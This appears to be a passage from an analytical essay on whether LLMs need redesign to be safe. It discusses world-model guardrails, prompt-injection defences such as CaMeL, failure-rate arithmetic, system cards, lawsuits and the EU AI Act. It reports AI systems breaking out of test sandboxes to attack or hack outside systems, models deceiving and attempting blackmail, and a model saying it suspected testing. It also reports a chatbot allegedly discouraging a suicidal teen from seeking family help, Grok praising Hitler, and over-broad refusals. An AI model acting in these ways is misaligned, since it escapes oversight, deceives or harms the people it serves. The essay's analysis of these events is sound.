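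In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. Keeping every action within the range of the training data prevented only some of the failures. In the two-room task, the world model's predicted cost was also almost no better than chance at telling bad plans from good ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

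These plans missed a goal but broke no guardrail, so they are indirect evidence about safety, but guardrails computed from the same predictions would be subject to the same errors. The dangerous route past the cook is the shortest, so a planner looking for the quickest permitted route will tend to choose it whenever the world model wrongly predicts that it is safe.

Tian and colleagues also found a fix. A small extra network infers from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39 to 76 percent and added at most about 3 percent to the planning time in any test.

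Kim and colleagues focused on the guardrails, using simulated parking. They drove the vehicle along a set of test paths, recorded the largest prediction error on each, and used these errors to set a safety margin. For example, with 99 test paths and a desired reliability of 95 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The shield then checks the guardrails for every position within the margin and keeps a plan only if the vehicle could still stop safely. For a truck with a trailer, the shield reduced the share of trials with a collision or other violation from 34.4 percent to zero and raised the share with successful parking from 60.4 to 82.3 percent. Across all three parking tasks, there were no violations in 288 trials with the shield, which suggests a true rate below about 1 percent.

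The mathematical guarantee behind the margin is narrower than these results suggest:

P(the vehicle stays within the margin at every step) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted failure rate, 5 percent in the example. It assumes that new paths resemble the test paths in a statistical sense, that obstacles stand still, and that a safe way to stop exists at the start. It also holds for a path fixed in advance. As Kim and colleagues note, extending it to the plan that the planner selects from many requires a further assumption, that the selected plan resembles the test paths as well. Tian and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that assumption when the search is long.

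A developer could calibrate a guardrail against demeaning jokes in the same way, but guaranteeing a failure rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 test cases, since with fewer the margin becomes infinite. A rate of one in a million would therefore require about a million reliably labeled jokes, and people disagree too much about which jokes are demeaning to supply those labels.

Both repairs add something around the trained world model and leave the model itself unchanged, so they are surface fixes by the standard that premise 2 applies to LLMs. LeCun could answer that guardrails are part of his design from the start, so strengthening them is part of building the system. That answer is reasonable for the shield, but it weakens the contrast with LLMs, because a company can also design an LLM product around a filter from the start.

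*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe. A representation may contain everything a robot needs for its task but omit something it needs to avoid an accident. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path, and notices the obstacle too late to stop. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that a world model often doesn't include the limits within which the system is safe. For example, a self-driving car tested in good visibility has to detect fog and also recognize that the tests no longer apply.

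*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one version of JEPA recovers the true variables of a simple kind of world, up to a linear transformation. Within the class of worlds the paper studies, the guarantee holds only if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, though it weakens gradually when the conditions are only roughly met. A yes-or-no variable, such as whether a child is in the kitchen, does not follow a bell curve. The proof is an advance for robots, but it does not extend to every fact a guardrail might depend on, and it does not address what counts as demeaning.

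### Estimating harm and proving safety

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI that has no goals of its own. One part forms theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories, so its answers come with probabilities. Used as a guard, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

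The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence of what someone wrote, rather than learn to continue the text as if it were the writer. From an insult on a forum, it would learn something about how people behave on forums without learning to behave that way itself. It could also estimate that a joke would offend a third of its likely readers, which is more informative than only labeling the joke offensive or inoffensive. Someone would still have to decide whether a third is too many. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to carry it out. No Scientist AI appears to be in general use.

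Guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has a world model and a specification of what is acceptable, as LeCun's design does. It adds a verifier, which must prove that the system's behavior meets the specification according to the world model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it does not. People could check such a proof without trusting the AI that found it.

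Finding proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024, now that an LLM has helped to produce millions of lines of checked mathematics. The harder parts are the world model and the specification, because a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Existing work is narrower. Ramnauth and colleagues describe VeriGuard, which verifies a policy for an LLM agent in advance and then checks each of the agent's actions against it. This suits rules such as "never delete a customer's file", but it requires people to write precise specifications by hand. A verifier could prove that a chatbot never prints a word from a certain list, but not that it never demeans anyone, because no one has a mathematical definition of demeaning someone.

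### Rules and separate channels

Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus has long favored, combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The network handles messy input such as speech or images, and the rules carry out steps that must be exact. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is a successful example. A language model suggests points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a rule-based program derives what follows.

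Ordinary LLM products already use a modest form of this idea. Before each token, software can set the probability of every token that would break a given grammar to zero. If a form needs a date, the model can then write only a date, whatever the prompt. Ramnauth and colleagues cite software libraries that guarantee valid syntax in this way. This is fully safety by construction, and it works with autoregressive generation, but it guarantees only the form of the output. The same technique could block every spelling of a slur that a developer lists, but a prejudiced remark such as "you wouldn't want one as your boss" would satisfy any grammar of English. Ramnauth and colleagues consider reliably combining neural networks with symbolic methods an open problem for rules that depend on context, particularly in socially sensitive settings.

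Two designs from 2025 address LLMs' tendency to confuse the user's words with those of a web page. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the vectors of all tokens from outside material by 90 degrees before the first layer, so the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. Existing open models fine-tuned to work with this change became less likely to obey instructions hidden in documents.

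CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, leaves the LLM unchanged and builds a system around it. One LLM receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A second LLM reads emails or web pages but cannot use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. On a standard test, the system completed 77 percent of tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

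Neither design does much about toxicity. They could stop a web page from secretly instructing an assistant to insult its user, but insults rarely arise that way. When the user asks for the insult, both designs treat the request as a legitimate instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not defend against attacks that only change the text an assistant writes. Still, both designs show that changing how an LLM system handles its input can bring a definite benefit, even if the model continues to write one token at a time.

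### Safety without breadth

Most of these designs have not been used in ways that could produce toxic output. A system that parks trucks writes no text, so its lack of insults is not evidence that its architecture prevents them. Premise 4 concerns general-purpose use, and no alternative has yet shown a range of abilities close to an LLM's.

The most advanced published JEPA systems have much narrower abilities. According to the abstract reproduced by Language Log, V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects without training on data from either laboratory. This is impressive, since robots usually need practice in the place where they work. But *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote,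 still describes such models' ability to support planning as limited, and tests its improvement on simple control tasks. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, deals with images and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that with 1.6 billion parameters it roughly matches other models with two billion on visual understanding, while needing just over a third as many decoding operations.

AMI Labs has published little that would change this picture. It says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails" and names industrial control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses, but it does not explain there how the guardrails would work. It also seems to have published no safety paper. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described a team of about a dozen people with no product and over a billion dollars in funding. A company vice president,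 Michael Rabbat, spoke in September of a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). This is not evidence against the idea, because a research company founded less than a year earlier would hardly have a finished safety method. LeCun told the audience at Brown that within five years we might, at best, be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

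LeCun argues that his design should eventually be safer than an LLM across a wide range of uses. Developers cannot train an LLM on every question in advance, but a guardrail on outcomes can apply to questions nobody anticipated. The rule about the knife applies in a kitchen the robot has never seen, as long as the robot can recognize a person and predict where the blade will go. A conversational system would need a world model that predicts how all sorts of people react to all sorts of remarks. Nobody has built one, and the obvious training data is the text of human conversations, including abusive ones.

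V-JEPA 2 has come closest to conversation by answering questions about videos, and its developers connected it to an LLM to do this. The LLM worded the answers using the world model's representation of the video. Anyone who offered this combination to the public as an assistant would have to keep the LLM from insulting people, with the same filters and training that other companies use now.

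## What it means to be safe for general-purpose use

Filters and training make an assistant's failures rarer but do not eliminate them, and a new architecture probably would not either. Whether an assistant that sometimes fails is safe therefore depends partly on how much harm the definition of "safe" permits.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a product safe may mean that it cannot do harm (absolute safety), that its risk is low enough to accept (acceptable risk), or that it does less harm than what people would use instead (comparative safety). A parent choosing a spoon for a baby wants something close to absolute safety. Airline passengers settle for acceptable risk. A doctor who prescribes a drug with severe side effects for a fatal disease relies on comparative safety.

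No system that converses freely is absolutely safe, whatever its design. If "safe" means absolutely safe, the claim that general-purpose systems need fundamental redesign to be safe is only vacuously true. No such system would be safe with or without a redesign, so the claim gives no reason to carry one out. LeCun's wording, that autoregressive models "cannot be made" non-toxic, suggests absolute safety. In that sense it is probably correct, but it also applies to objective-driven AI.

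Acceptable risk depends on how often harm happens and how bad it is:

expected harm per day = N × (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …)

Here N is the number of replies a day, p₁ is the probability that a reply does one kind of harm, h₁ is how bad that harm is, and so on for every other kind. An LLM is acceptably safe if the total stays below some limit. The redesign argument claims that no added safeguard can bring an LLM below the limit, which may be true of some harms, such as help with weapons, and false of others, such as insults. Somebody also has to choose the limit. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic assesses its own product and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than as a number.

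The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer marginal risk as a way to compare safety in the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that from existing models and non-AI technology. With a larger group of researchers, they had found that openly released models added little risk by automatically finding software vulnerabilities, but a good deal by making intimate images of people without their consent. The finding about vulnerabilities needs re-examining because models have become far better at detecting them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark.

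Whether an LLM assistant is less toxic than the alternative depends on what it replaces. It is less toxic than many web forums, though perhaps not less toxic than a librarian. Nobody can compare it with an objective-driven assistant, because none exists. Comparative safety therefore does not currently support the argument for redesign, though it would if someone built such an assistant and it proved less toxic.

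### One bad reply in 100,000

Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is bad and that an assistant gives two billion replies a day. It then gives 20,000 bad replies a day, or 7.3 million a year. A user who receives 20 replies a day receives 7,300 a year, and the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 7%

One day's bad replies could fill a newspaper, yet 93 percent of users would not see one all year. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on how harmful the replies are. Many people would probably accept it if all of them were mild insults, but hardly anyone would if each encouraged a suicidal person to kill themselves.

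The 7 percent figure also holds only if every user runs the same risk. At 20 replies each, two billion replies a day go to 100 million users. If all the bad replies went to one million of them, each of those users would receive about seven a year and would almost certainly get at least one. The average rate would still be one in 100,000, so a developer who reports only the average could miss the problem. Those million users might be people in a mental crisis, or speakers of a language that the filters handle badly.

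Failures can also cluster in time, because millions of conversations run on the same parameters and usually the same instructions. If a faulty update made one reply in a hundred bad for 16 hours, the assistant would give about 13 million bad replies, almost two years' worth at the normal rate. A human workforce rarely fails like this, because thousands of employees don't all change their behavior at once. A developer can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first.

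An assistant that sends two billion replies a day would need a failure rate below one in two billion to average fewer than one bad reply a day. To confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to examine about six billion replies, or three days of the assistant's output, without finding a bad one.

### Products without a stated purpose

Some critics doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose product properly. People normally test a product against its purpose. Engineers load a bridge with the heaviest traffic it should carry, and medical researchers try a drug on people with the disease it should treat. A general-purpose assistant has no stated purpose, so no list of tests for it is complete.

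Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly capable AI that several companies hope to build. Most of their paper traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement, but the point about testing doesn't depend on that history. The abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts undefined systems with systems that have specific applications and that engineers can evaluate by standard principles. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. The argument fits a hypothetical AGI better than an existing LLM, because anyone with access to an LLM can test it, even if nobody knows all the uses people will find for it.

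Marcus draws a similar conclusion in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, excerpted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Marcus writes that the industry cannot guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and that in studies, such systems have deceived people and attempted blackmail. By contrast, Marcus argues, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower." In *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025), Marcus adds that specialized tools are often more effective.

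This is right about blackmail, since a program that outputs only protein shapes can't threaten anyone. But narrow systems cause other harms. A program that designs only molecules, for example, might design a poison. Narrow tasks also can't always be tested completely. A driverless car has one job, but nobody can list everything that may appear on a street. Waymo supports its claim to safety largely by comparing how often its cars and human drivers crash. A company can collect similar comparative evidence about a chatbot.

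Jeffrey Snover, the engineer behind Microsoft's PowerShell, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Chatbots*. He says a safety analysis has to define a system, its goals and its possible losses. A general-purpose chatbot's goal is to answer whatever the user asks. Because that goal is unlimited, in his view, so are the possible losses, and developers can only patch each failure as it comes up. Snover calls safety under these conditions a mathematical impossibility.

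A model that can fail in an unlimited number of ways is not absolutely safe, but its risk can still be acceptable, because the total probability of all those failures can be tiny. For example, if the first kind of failure has a probability of one in two million per reply, and each further kind is half as likely as the one before, the probabilities add up to one in a million.

Testers also don't need a complete list, since a random sample of real conversations can reveal failures that nobody predicted. But they can draw that sample only after people start using the product. Developers therefore have weaker evidence when they launch a general-purpose assistant than when they launch a narrow one, and must compensate with a gradual release and close monitoring. It is reasonable to require these measures, but needing them does not make safe general-purpose use impossible.

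### A chatbot for banking

Snover recommends building each chatbot for a stated purpose. For a banking chatbot, developers would first list its tasks, such as account inquiries, transaction history, loan applications and fraud alerts. They would then map these tasks in an embedding space, which represents texts as points and places those with similar meanings close together. Software would check every message and reply, and stop any that fell outside the banking region. Snover grants that the chatbot could still miscalculate a customer's loan eligibility, but regards that as a normal software bug.

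A topic check on a bank's chatbot would stop a request for a racist limerick, but probably not a question about why immigrants never pay back their loans, because both the question and a bigoted answer would be about banking. The check would also allow a polite reply that treats a speaker of African American English as a worse credit risk. A general assistant has the same problems of toxicity and bias, and they are no easier to fix if they are called normal bugs.

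A narrow purpose also makes very strict filters practical. A customer who can't get a poem from a bank's chatbot loses almost nothing, but the same filters would make a general assistant far less useful.

To explain why the bank refused a loan, a banking chatbot may need to know credit law, economics and some ethics. It can still decline to use that knowledge for anything except banking. A reader commenting under Snover's post therefore goes too far in arguing that banking has no boundary because a useful banker has to know about everything. The boundary will be blurred, though, and customers will notice when the chatbot refuses a reasonable question.

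Snover also hopes for a single front end that passes each request to one of many separately certified AIs. If those AIs together covered everything people ask, the combined system would be a general-purpose product again. Someone would have to test how it handles requests that fit none of the specialized AIs or more than one.

Snover's remedy does not support fundamental redesign. The banking chatbot is an ordinary LLM with added filters, so he evidently thinks filters can be enough when the task is limited. His is an argument for narrower products built on the same models.

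### Safety in a setting

In an earlier post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover describes a system that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Such a system can do little harm, however clever or malicious the model inside it is. But safety also depends on what people use the system for. If the same model could only answer "edible" or "poisonous" about wild mushrooms, one wrong answer might kill someone.

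Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that safety is, with a few exceptions, a property of a system in its setting and not of a model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses can check the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model.

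If safety depends on the setting, "Are LLMs safe?" has no answer until someone specifies one. The same model can be acceptable in a programmer's editor and unacceptable in a talking toy. General-purpose use leaves the user's task open, but the company providing the assistant still determines other parts of the setting, such as whether children can sign up, whether the company keeps records, which tools the assistant can operate and how quickly a person reviews complaints.

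Their claim fits toxicity less well, as they acknowledge. A model usually has enough context to recognize that it is insulting the user, because it has the conversation. It lacks context in cases such as the novelist's villain, where it can't verify that the threats are for a novel. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Measures in the model matter most when anyone can download it, because the downloader can run it without the others.

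According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different levels of protection. The company says Fable's stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

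This reverses Snover's approach, in which a banking chatbot blocks everything outside one permitted field. Fable permits everything except a few dangerous fields. This works better for harms confined to one field, such as weapons research, than for toxicity, which can appear in any conversation. The filter was also too broad at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered it in the first version, Fable 5. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

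### How often current models fail

Companies publish the results of their own safety tests in documents called system cards. The tests include clearly harmful requests, which the model should refuse or answer safely, and harmless requests on sensitive topics, which it should answer. *Section 8* summarizes part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.06 percent of the harmless ones. The older Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.27 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.71 percent of the harmless ones.

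These rates come from a test made up of difficult requests, so they are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. Estimating the ordinary rates requires knowing how common such requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, one in 100 is harmless but sensitive, and each model gives two billion replies a day.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered badly in the test | 0.73% | 2.16% |
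| Harmless requests refused in the test | 0.71% | 0.06% |
| Bad answers a day in the example | 14,600 | 43,200 |
| Needless refusals a day in the example | 142,000 | 12,000 |

The rates of bad answers are 0.7 and 2.2 per 100,000 replies, so a rate on the order of one in 100,000 is realistic if the assumptions are roughly right. Mythos Preview would give 28,600 more bad answers a day but 130,000 fewer needless refusals. It would be the better choice only if a bad answer were less than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is quite possible for a mildly rude joke but out of the question for requests about weapons.

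Later cards from Anthropic report small gains and small losses. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests. It responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence campaigns. When it worked as an agent without the commercial product's safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that some of these measures slipped but considers most of the rates still very high.

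Some of OpenAI's newer models have also done worse on safety than earlier ones. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 percent on one OpenAI safety test, where GPT-5.4-Thinking had scored 99.8 percent. Failures rose from 2 to 37 in every 1,000, although Mowshowitz doubts that a test with a score of 99.8 percent is realistic. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found its November 2026 models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and partly fixed this by adjusting what the models refuse. The model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, gave changes from the previous model instead of absolute rates, so readers can't rank the three companies from their own reports.

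This evidence suggests that a new model is not automatically safer than the last. It also suggests that safeguards can work, because a model that mishandles 1 or 2 percent of clearly harmful requests refuses or safely answers the other 98 or 99 percent.

At rates this high, grading errors start to matter. If a grader wrongly fails one good answer in a hundred, a perfect model scores 99 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that when Fable 5.2's answers conflict with the grading rules, the answers are often right. If so, the model is better than its score suggests, but small changes in the score reveal little about safety.

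Tests from outside the companies are fewer and narrower. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, several Llama models complied with hateful prompts less often than either Claude model above gave bad answers to harmful requests, but Anthropic's tests cover many other kinds of harm. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design were among those who tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as part of an assessment of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations rather than everyday rudeness.

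### Failures in public use

Average rates do little to predict the failures that become public scandals. Snover traces these failures to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users deliberately taught it racial slurs and Nazi propaganda. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Snover regards every later chatbot as an attempt to patch the same flaw.

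Unlike Tay, most current assistants do not update their parameters from what strangers tell them. Grok came closer to repeating the episode in July 2025, when it praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The update included an instruction not to worry about offending people. This one change in the instructions affected conversations across the platform at once.

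The incident partly supports premise 3 of the redesign argument, since the model could still write such posts and did so in public. But xAI's instructions had pushed the model toward writing them, and xAI stopped the posts by removing those instructions. A company that tested its updates properly would probably have caught the problem. The incident is better evidence of carelessness at xAI than of a limit on what safeguards can do.

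The lawsuits over self-harm are more troubling. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It acknowledged when the suit was filed that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

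A toxicity filter would have helped little in a case like this, because the danger lay in a friendly tone and in replies that gave the user what he asked for. A test of single requests would miss it too. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm check only whether a reply breaks the company's policy, not whether it helps or harms the user, which is what matters.

An LLM's writing can sound right without helping the people it is meant for. In Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren’t Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard*, the psychologist David Yeager describes asking an LLM to write a speech that would calm pupils before their first middle-school math class. The speech sounded like something a teacher would say but did not reduce their anxiety. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on speeches by expert teachers, its speeches had about 80 percent of the benefit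 of the experts' own. The experiment used early models, but newer ones still need to be tested for their effect on people. Yeager and colleagues want developers to do this for each use, a large task for a product with countless uses, since even clinical psychologists often disagree about which advice is best.

Developers can at least correct some weaknesses quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website and left the models themselves unchanged, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

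In 2026, "unsafe" also came to cover much more than what a chatbot writes. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists the main incidents. OpenAI's agents left their test environment to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI later disclosed further breaches. In September, Google announced that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Millar concludes that the companies do not control their most advanced models. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the way OpenAI set up its experiments, as LeCun does, and notes that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems. Both explanations can be right, because a model that breaks out when someone removes its restrictions is less safe than one that does not, even if removing them was reckless.

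Anthropic measured this tendency in a deliberately weakened test environment, where the model could solve most tasks only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. This large improvement came in less than half a year, without a new architecture. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its behavior outside tests is harder to predict.

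### What European law requires

Industry also used the lack of a stated purpose to argue for lighter regulation while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, according to a 2023 account by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Some argued that because general-purpose models have no defined objective, the law should treat them differently or leave them out. In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed any legal liability for the models' developers. AI Now considered this a major loophole. Gebru and Torres instead conclude from the lack of a stated purpose that researchers should not try to build such systems.

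The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, permits general-purpose models and regulates them as a separate category. The 2022 draft defined that category by what the provider intended the system to do. The final text defines it by whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a company can't escape the rules by declining to state a purpose.

Providers of such models must document them, publish a summary of the training content and give information about them to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for openly released models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to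 enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it aims for acceptable risk rather than absolute safety. It doesn't require any particular architecture. Systemic risks are large-scale, such as serious effects on public health or fundamental rights across society. An occasional slur would be unlikely to count, but widespread discrimination might.

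The Act also regulates particular uses, and a narrow purpose can bring stricter rules. Assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants are both high-risk uses. If Snover's banking chatbot assessed customers' creditworthiness, it would be subject to requirements that an ordinary chatbot is not, even though its developers could test it more thoroughly. A general assistant can also be put to a high-risk use without its developer's involvement. If an employer adapts one to rank job applicants, the law can treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the required testing and documentation.

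## One class of AI among several, or a common basis

An employer who wants to rank job applicants can adapt a general assistant or buy software built only for ranking them. Buyers in many fields face this choice, and their decisions will largely determine whether LLMs become one class of AI among several or the common basis for most of it. LeCun expects them to be one class among several. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he called LLMs very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

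### Three versions of the prediction

The Harvard slides liken LLMs to the brain's language areas and describe an LLM as one component of a larger system in which other components perceive and plan. The prediction can also mean that LLMs remain complete products but work alongside equally important specialized systems, such as those that drive cars. In the strongest version, which LeCun predicted at Davos, more advanced systems replace LLMs between January 2028 and January 2030.

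| Version | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs become a component of larger systems | A separate planner plans much better than the LLM does | The LLM plans as well as a separate planner |
| LLMs work beside specialized systems of equal weight | Specialized systems stay ahead of general models on the same tests | A general model matches them without using them as tools |
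| Other systems replace LLMs | People give the work they now give chatbots to systems without an LLM | LLMs still do most of that work in 2030 |

Someone who expects LLMs to become the common basis of AI expects the outcomes in the right-hand column. The condition about tools matters because an assistant that runs a protein program and reports the result has not replaced the program. The versions can also be true together, since a robot may contain an LLM while weather services use something else.

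### Proteins, weather and driving

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case of specialized AI keeping a lead over general LLMs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and AlphaFold 3, released the same year, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules. No general LLM appears to have matched AlphaFold unaided. Meta's ESMFold came closest to a language-model approach, using a network that learned to fill in missing amino acids much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. It was far faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average. ESMFold can't hold a conversation either, so it is evidence that the training method works on proteins, not that a chatbot can predict their structure.

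Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast learned from four decades of global weather records. In 2024 it beat the leading conventional ensemble forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. In November 2025 Google reported that a newer model, WeatherNext 2, beat its predecessor on 99.9 percent of the combinations of weather variable and forecast period. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's rain normally looks up a forecast, and no chatbot is known to compute forecasts this well by itself.

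Driving is less clear-cut. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. In 2024 its researchers tested a more general approach with EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini that takes in camera images and outputs the car's planned path as text. EMMA did well on public tests of planning, but it was not a replacement for Waymo's driving software because it could take in only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing.

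LeCun has a general explanation for such gaps. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, whereas the possible futures of a video are effectively infinite. But no computer could list every possible text either. A 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible versions, while a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each color, has about 10^473,000. LLMs don't need to list every answer because they multiply the probabilities of one token after another, and a program can build an image piece by piece in the same way.

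LeCun has a stronger argument when he objects that predicting every detail of a video wastes effort, a problem JEPA is designed to avoid. His opponent, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, compared token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule also produced great complexity, and saw no sign that LLMs had stopped improving. Both could be right about their own examples, since Brown drew his evidence from mathematics and LeCun drew his from household robots.

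### Investment in world models

Investors have backed LeCun's view. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. The company had no product, but investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office valued it at $3.5 billion before adding their money, which bought them about 23 percent of it.

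AMI Labs does not promise a product soon. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company is starting with fundamental research, unlike a startup that releases a product in three months. An early partner is Nabla, a French digital health company. By September, AMI had also begun work in manufacturing and biomedicine but planned no public announcements about products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

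Other world-model companies have produced more. World Labs, cofounded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, offers Marble, a program that generates scenes people can explore. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports that AMD expects the research to guide its plans for chips and software. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) presents the deal as part of AMD's competition with Nvidia. So AMD could profit from the purchase even if world models never rival LLMs.

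Odyssey, which raised $310 million in June, connects one world model to a different controller for each use, such as a robot arm, a drone or a character in a game. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to train an AI to control several robot arms, and that the robots corrected failed grasps although the training data contained none. A controller trained on about two hours of one video game also worked in another. If these results hold up outside the company's demonstrations, they are better evidence than any funding round that large language models are one class of AI among several.

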